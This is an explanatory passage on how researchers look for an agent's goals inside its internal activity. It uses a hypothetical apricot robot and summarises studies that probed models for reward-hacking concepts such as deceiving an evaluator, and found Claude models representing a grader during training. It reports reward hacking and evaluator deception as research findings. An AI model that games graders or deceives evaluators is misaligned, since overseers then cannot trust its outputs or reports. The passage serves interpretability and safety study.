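Researchers can also look for an agent's goal in its internal activity. In the apricot robot, they would look for one variable that predicts whether the plate will hold an apricot and another that predicts whether the signal will come on. They would then change one variable without changing the other and see whether the robot's plan changed.

Finding a variable is easier than showing that the agent uses it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for three concepts related to reward hacking: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and knowing that an evaluator will check the output. For each concept, the researchers compared a model's internal activity on 60 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept. The resulting measure correctly classified all 20 pairs they had set aside. The model therefore contained this information, but this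 test alone cannot show that the model used it when it hacked a reward.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid. From the model's internal activity, simple classifiers could recover a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal. But when the researchers replaced parts of this activity, the model's moves did not reliably change. The model may not use the map to choose its moves, or the replacement may have missed other places where the model stores the same information.

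*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse in such experiments: whether a model contains some information, whether it normally uses that information to choose, and whether changing the information can change the choice. In one version of Qwen2.5, information about incentives had little influence on ordinary decisions in strategic games, but the researchers could still change decisions by amplifying it. So changing a model's decisions by altering information inside it does not prove that the model normally uses that information to choose.

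Some evidence suggests that a model's representation of a grader affects its behaviour. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. Weakening the representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model normally uses the representation for at least some choices. Anthropic described the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, so they do not show that the grader's approval is the model's overall goal.

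To use this approach on the apricot robot, researchers would also have to label its variables correctly. If they identify the "apricot" variable from scenes in which a full plate always comes with a signal, they may find the variable for the signal instead. They would need scenes in which a fake apricot fools the observer, and others in which she fails to notice a real one.
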